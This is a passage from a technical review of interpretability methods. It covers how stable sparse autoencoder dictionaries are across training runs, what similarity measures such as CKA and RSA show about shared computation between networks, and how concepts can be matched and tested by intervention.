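The archetypal SAE was less stable than an ordinary TopK SAE when Brzozowski and Chung gave its runs different random starts on Pythia-160M. The average distance between nearest dictionary vectors ended at about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs. The archetypal SAE had seemed to combine the stability of the older method with the accuracy of a TopK SAE, but Brzozowski and Chung point out that all the runs behind that result began with the same cluster centres as their dictionary vectors, so the dictionaries were identical before training started.

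They also found that activations far from zero inflate the cosine. The average cosine between cluster centres in DINOv2 fell from 0.30 to about zero after they subtracted the mean activation. Fel and colleagues say they standardised their data, which would prevent this, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

This is a serious objection to the 0.93 figure. A fixed start makes an analysis repeatable, but it gives no evidence that the concepts belong to the network. However, a fixed start doesn't explain all the benefits Fel and colleagues report. On images composed of four known objects, archetypal SAEs on DINOv2 had entries that identified the objects with about 95% accuracy, compared with 81% for TopK SAEs.

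*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) searches for the best strengths of the dictionary entries for each input, whereas an ordinary SAE calculates them in a single step. In vision and language models, this raised the agreement between dictionaries by 17.6% and between strengths by 35.9%, relative to the average of six types of SAE. In artificial data, methods that agreed more across seeds also recovered the true features better. The correlation between agreement and recovery was 0.90 for the dictionaries and 0.99 for the strengths. This is the best evidence that stability is a sign of correctness, but every true feature in those data was a straight direction.

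### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not a complete list of what the network uses. Different dictionaries of the same network may therefore each be useful. Song and colleagues reply that a decomposition is more useful to science if its parts are stable, because researchers otherwise have to interpret every new dictionary from scratch.

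An SAE can also be useful to classifiers without being fully trained. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with some weights frozen at random values came within 3–8% of fully trained ones when classifiers could use five entries.

The pragmatic view works well for finding a concept in one network and testing what it does. It doesn't support the claim that another network lacks the concept, because a useful dictionary can leave out concepts the network has. RSVC has less of this problem than methods that match two dictionaries. It predicts A's concept from B's raw activations, so it can't miss a counterpart just because B's dictionary left it out. The seed can still change which of A's concepts the researcher tests.

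CKA avoids the problem because it has no dictionary to train. The same activations always give the same score, and a network compared with itself scores exactly 1. The activations rebuilt from the two dictionaries for the ring would have a CKA of 1. But CKA can't identify a concept that one network lacks, and its score may hardly change if that concept is weak.

### A test that would settle the question

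The decisive experiment would be to train many SAEs, from independent random starts, on each of two networks with a known difference, such as the pink-square networks from the RSVC experiments. The next step would be to match SAE entries by the effect of removing them, as Li did, and compare the matches between SAEs of the same network with those between SAEs of different networks.

Extracted concepts are stable enough to compare if dictionaries for the same network agree clearly better with each other than with dictionaries for the other network, and if nearly every run finds the square in the first network and no counterpart in the second. Lists of missing concepts are unreliable if other concepts with a large effect on the output seem to be missing as often when two dictionaries for one network are compared as when the two networks are compared. The researcher should then repeat the test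 with a square whose colour varies around the colour wheel, because a method that finds a single direction every time could still divide the ring of colours differently in each run.

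## Does similarity mean shared computation?

A high similarity score shows that a later layer could extract similar information from two networks, but it does not by itself show that they compute their outputs in the same way. How much more we can infer from the score depends on how many different solutions the task allows.

### CKA as agreement between linear readouts

A linear readout is a weighted sum of the activations of a layer's neurons, with the weights chosen to predict a target such as a bird's wing length. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that CKA measures how well the readouts of two layers agree, averaged over many targets.

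Let X and Y be the centred activation matrices of two layers for the same n photographs, and let z list the target's value for each photograph. The readout weights w for X maximise

zᵀXw / n − (b/2) ‖w‖².

The first term is large when the readout rises and falls with the target, and the second keeps the weights small. Setting the derivative to zero gives w = Xᵀz / (bn). The readout Xw is therefore proportional to Kz, where K = XXᵀ is the layer's table of similarities between photographs. The same steps for Y give a readout proportional to Lz, where L = YYᵀ.

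The dot product of the two readouts, zᵀKLz, measures their agreement. Averaging it over random targets with uncorrelated values of equal variance gives Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ, the numerator of linear CKA. Dividing by the typical size of each layer's readouts gives CKA.

The four-photograph example shows what goes into this average. Leaving out constant factors, the agreement for each target is:

| Target | Case A: same concepts, different strengths | Case B: different weak concept |
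|---|---|---|
| Blue plumage | 100 × 1 = 100 | 100 × 100 = 10,000 |
| Hooked beak | 1 × 100 = 100 | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Sky background | 0 × 0 = 0 | 0 × 1 = 0 |
| Total | 200 | 10,000 |
| Total divided by 10,001 (CKA) | 0.02 | 0.9999 |

In case A, the two layers' readouts have exactly the same pattern for "blue" and for "hooked", and differ only in size. In case B, the readouts are completely different for two of the three targets, but "blue" makes up nearly all of the total.

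CCA fits the same scheme if the penalty applies to the variance of the readout instead of the size of its weights. Each readout is then the ordinary least-squares prediction of the target, and the normalised average is the mean squared canonical correlation. Harvey and colleagues prove that a small Procrustes distance between suitably normalised layers guarantees similar readouts on average, but the reverse holds only when the layers differ in few dimensions.

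This gives CKA a clear meaning, but it doesn't show that two networks share a computation. The average weights every possible target equally, including countless targets that neither network uses. A readout also shows only that the next layer could extract some information, not that it does. A researcher with a particular hypothesis could instead fix the target, for example "blue jay or not", and compare the two readouts for that target alone, an option that Harvey and colleagues suggest exploring.

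### Usable information

Almudévar and Ortega reach a similar conclusion from information theory. They define the usable information in a layer Z about a target T as

H(T) − H(T | Z),

where H(T | Z) is the lowest average prediction loss that any decoder from a chosen family can reach using Z, and H(T) is the lowest loss without it. The answer depends on the family. The neuron that stores two rare properties, for instance, holds more usable information for a nonlinear decoder than for a linear one.

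One test compared two layers by measuring how much of each layer's variance a decoder could predict from the other, and took the lower of the two values as the score. When the decoders were limited to rotation and uniform scaling, this score correlated strongly with CKA (R² = 0.937) and RSA (0.912), and less strongly with SVCCA (0.650). The test covered only fully connected networks, and the link to CKA is an observed correlation rather than a theorem.

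They also prove that if two layers can each reproduce the other without loss, both support the same tasks. Their experimental results were consistent with this. As the similarity between two layers approached 1, a stitched network became almost certain to keep at least 95% of its accuracy. Stitching also often worked between dissimilar layers, because two layers can carry the same information about the species and differ in everything else.

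"Without loss" is a strict condition. In case B, the best rotation and scaling predicts 98% of the variance in each direction, but no readout of X can recover the sky. Even when the condition holds, it concerns only the information available at one layer. Two networks can obtain the same information by different steps and use it differently afterwards.

### Equally accurate features with unequal variance

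Case B would matter little if the features that trained networks relied on most also accounted for the most variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested this with small networks trained to output two independent features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd.

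In *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), networks learned to output both an easy and a hard feature perfectly on new inputs. But in the last hidden layer, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%. If each feature occupied a single direction, the easy one would count about 100 times as much in CKA.

The network used the hard feature despite its small share. Adding or subtracting the direction for one feature could flip the network's answers about that feature without changing its answers about the other. Flipping the answers about the hard feature took a smaller change.

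Part of the imbalance arose because networks learn easy features first. Training on the hard feature first reduced the imbalance. The rest arose because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, it can compute whether exactly one of P and Q is true by checking for "P or Q" and excluding "both", or by checking for "P without Q" and "Q without P". These methods produce different intermediate activations, so the variance spreads over more directions.

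These biases can reverse the ranking of networks under RSA. Some networks trained on the same hard features looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy features. A network trained on one easy and one hard feature looked much like a network trained on the easy feature alone. That second result is partly right, because both networks compute the easy feature, but the score barely reflects that only one of them also computes the hard feature.

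The direction of the bias varies between architectures. Convolutional networks without skip connections gave the most variance to colour, the easiest feature, while ResNets gave more to shape when they classified single objects. Researchers therefore can't assume that a feature with little variance is unimportant.

The 2025 paper adds an extreme example from cryptography. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data, so that decrypting each step gives the result of the ordinary calculation. The encrypted and ordinary calculations could follow the same algorithm, yet a linear readout could find no similarity between them. Such encryption is too slow for many practical uses, which hints at why real networks might use simpler formats.

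### How much freedom a task leaves

Braun and colleagues showed that linear networks can solve a task with hidden activations in the shape of an elephant. To test how this freedom in the hidden activations affects comparisons, they moved two-layer networks at random through the set of weights that solve a task perfectly. Without further restrictions, RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function. How well regression predicted one network's activations from another's depended mainly on which kind of solution each had, and only slightly on whether they computed the same function.

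ReLU networks have less freedom, but still enough to change a similarity score. A researcher can add hidden neurons with arbitrary incoming weights and no outgoing ones, which alters the layer's similarity table without affecting the output. Changing only the output weights gives the network a new function but leaves every hidden activation, and therefore every similarity score at that layer, the same.

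Yet trained networks often look alike, and Braun and colleagues offer one reason. A two-layer network with one weight per layer outputs w₂w₁x. If the output should equal x, any pair of weights with w₁w₂ = 1 works. But each weight multiplies any noise in the other, so for inputs of size 1 the expected squared error grows with w₁² + w₂². That sum is 100.01 for weights of 10 and 0.1, but only 2 when both weights are 1.

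In larger linear networks, resistance to noise in the weights also favours solutions with small activations and small output weights. For these solutions, the task fully determines the similarity table. Neither good performance on new data nor resistance to noise in the inputs has this effect. Two networks that learn the same task may therefore look similar if training favours weights that are robust to noise. Similarity is evidence about the function only when there is reason to think that training favoured such weights.

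### Matching scores with differently organised neurons

Braun and colleagues constructed many of their solutions, but Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) produced a similar separation by training, in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*. They trained 40 small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits, 20 in the ordinary way and 20 with an extra loss that made neurons preferring the same digit respond more alike. Both groups were about 98.5% accurate.

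To compare how the neurons were organised, the researchers treated each neuron as a point whose coordinates are its responses to the inputs. They then measured how well the distances between neurons in one network could match those in another.

| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with clustered neurons |
|---|---|---|
| CKA with ordinary networks | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Similarity of neuron organisation | 0.958 | 0.502 |
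| Attribution overlap, fully connected layer | 0.463 | 0.407 |
| Accuracy on strongly blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

RSA and Procrustes didn't distinguish the groups either. Attribution estimates how much each neuron contributes to an answer, and the lower overlap means that the sets of neurons used for different digits were more separate.

The fall in neuron similarity alone would not be a strong objection to CKA, since a rotation, which CKA is meant to ignore, also reorganises the neurons. The drop in accuracy on blurred digits is a stronger objection because it is a difference in behaviour that didn't show up in the scores, but the difference is small. The attribution results only suggest different internal steps, because they come from gradients and not from switching neurons off. Bertram and colleagues say that their map of the neurons doesn't identify causal circuits.

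### Language models with similar activations and different answers

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) looked for the same separation in language models. They gave 800 problems on mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions to 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They computed linear CKA from the activations at the last token of each problem and averaged it over all pairs of models.

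| Problems or layers compared | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Problems that at most 4 models solved | 0.897 |
| Problems that at least 10 models solved | 0.830 |
| Mathematics only, hard problems | 0.76 |
| Mathematics only, easy problems | 0.89 |
| Layers before a classifier could predict whether the answer would be right | 0.875 |
| Layers after that point | 0.274 |

Overall, CKA between models was higher on the problems they tended to get wrong. It was also higher when two models gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906). Two networks can therefore have high CKA but different outputs, in which case at least some of their steps must differ.

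The exact values are uncertain because each difficulty group had only about 200 problems, few enough to inflate CKA for layers with thousands of neurons. In a control test, untrained models scored 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models. The hard and easy groups were similar in size, so inflation is less likely to explain the gap between their scores than to explain the high scores themselves.

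Usama and Chang also tested whether the models represent the correctness of their answers in similar ways, and whether they use that information. A classifier trained to predict one model's correctness was 66% accurate on another's, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been 62.9% accurate. Removing the directions that predict correctness changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of answers, depending on the test. They conclude that the models encode this information without using it to answer. But these directions may only reflect how difficult a problem looks, which a model doesn't need to know to solve it. The study shows that similar activations don't guarantee similar answers, but it is weaker evidence about how the models' reasoning differs, because it didn't compare their reasoning steps directly.

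Mathematics was the exception, with the models more alike on the problems they solved. Usama and Chang attribute this to arithmetic having few correct algorithms, but they say this explanation was made after the fact and needs its own test.

### When a hard task forces networks to align

*Contravariance Theory* gives the strongest argument that similarity can indicate shared computation, based on the idea that hard tasks have few solutions. It distinguishes weak alignment, in which a linear map plus a shift turns one layer's activations into the other's, from strong alignment, in which individual neurons match except for their scale.

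Its first theorem concerns two networks with weak alignment at two adjacent layers, measured before the nonlinear function. A ReLU neuron's response bends where its input crosses zero, and the next layer adds up these bent responses. A linear map between the networks can stretch or mix the responses, but it can't move a bend to different photographs. So if a neuron in A produces a bend that the next layer uses, B must have a neuron that bends at the same photographs, and the theorem shows that the two neurons match. A purely linear network has no bends, which is why Braun and colleagues could rotate its hidden layer freely.

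The share of A's neurons with a match is at least

m / d,

where d is the width of the layer and m is the smallest number of neurons whose nonlinear effect the task requires there. A harder task has a larger m. If a layer has 512 neurons and the task requires only 50, the guarantee covers about 10% of them.

A second theorem shows that the earlier layers also align, neuron by neuron, if the final layers are weakly aligned and the networks are minimal, meaning that their layers contain no redundant neurons. The exceptions occupy a vanishingly small part of the space of possible weights. When the layers align this way, the networks go through matching steps on the inputs considered, which is close to the strongest meaning of "the same representation".

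Real networks may not meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires the final layers' activations to correspond, so equal accuracy or even identical labels aren't enough. If the activations align imperfectly, the possible error grows by some factor with each layer further back. The paper doesn't estimate these factors, but if each were 2, the squared error could grow about a million times over ten layers. The paper also doesn't establish how close trained networks are to minimal or whether training tends to produce the exceptional weights.

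None of this contradicts the digit experiment, because recognising handwritten digits is easy by current standards and the extra loss could reorganise neurons that the task did not require. Minimality rules out the unread neurons that Braun and colleagues added to a ReLU network.

According to the theory, near-perfect CKA implies a close fit after rotation and scaling, and therefore weak alignment. Low CKA implies little, because copying or rescaling neurons can lower it. Even near-perfect scores need careful interpretation, since a concept was missing in case B despite a CKA of 0.9999. The paper predicts that among networks that perform well, regression will track behaviour better than raw CKA or RSA. An earlier comparison found the opposite, which the paper attributes to the many untrained and weak networks in that comparison.

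In transformers, the matching applies to attention heads and feed-forward neurons, but not to the individual axes of the residual stream, the running total that skip connections carry from layer to layer. Weak alignment can still spread through that stream.

### Do matched concepts escape these problems?

Comparing concepts removes some of the difficulty. RSVC's rescaling would let it detect the hard feature in Lampinen's networks, even though that feature accounts for only 5% of the variance. SAEs are less reliable because, as Lampinen and colleagues warn, their squared-error training may also favour high-variance features. An SAE dictionary that explains 90% of the variance could omit the hard feature.

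We learn little from even a perfect match about the steps that produced the concept. Two networks can both represent "exactly one of P and Q" but each compute it by a different one of the two routes described above. Comparing concepts in earlier layers might reveal the difference, if the dictionaries include the intermediate concepts.

Nor does a match show what happens next. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, gives a precise example involving one network and two tasks. When training adjusts the output weights after one example, the adjustment is the product of the activation vector a and the error vector e, which records how far each output was from the correct value. The similarity between the adjustments for two examples is therefore

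(a · a′)(e · e′).

Suppose two tasks use the same photographs but have no labels in common, and the errors for each task involve only its own labels. Then e · e′ is always zero. The activations are identical, so CKA is 1 and any dictionary would be identical too, but the two tasks change the output weights in unrelated ways.

Sweeney found a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B by keeping the prompts fixed and changing the words that stood for the answers. Activation similarity identified the best source of training data 20% of the time, no better than chance, while a measure that included the errors did so 66.7% of the time. Comparing activations therefore leaves out a lot of information about how a network would learn, but this result doesn't show that two trained networks use a concept differently.

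RSVC's importance score addresses how a network uses a concept, but changing the concepts directly is a stronger test. Suppose another network, D, represents both concepts, as A and B from the bird example do, and names blue jays by either the tail or the sky. A researcher shows all three networks a blue jay against the sky.

| Change to the activations | A: tail | B: sky | D: either |
|---|---|---|---|
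| None | blue jay | blue jay | blue jay |
| Suppress the tail | another bird | blue jay | blue jay |
| Suppress the sky | blue jay | another bird | blue jay |
| Suppress both | another bird | another bird | another bird |

A less thorough test could wrongly suggest that A and D work alike. For example, adding a strong tail concept to a photograph of a gull would make both output "blue jay". Lampinen and colleagues give this kind of masking as one reason why a successful intervention doesn't prove that an explanation is complete. They also point out that researchers usually use tools such as regression and clustering to choose what to change, so they don't test features that those tools miss. The last row of the table offers a partial check. If D still classified the bird correctly with both concepts suppressed, it would have to be using something missing from the researcher's list of concepts.
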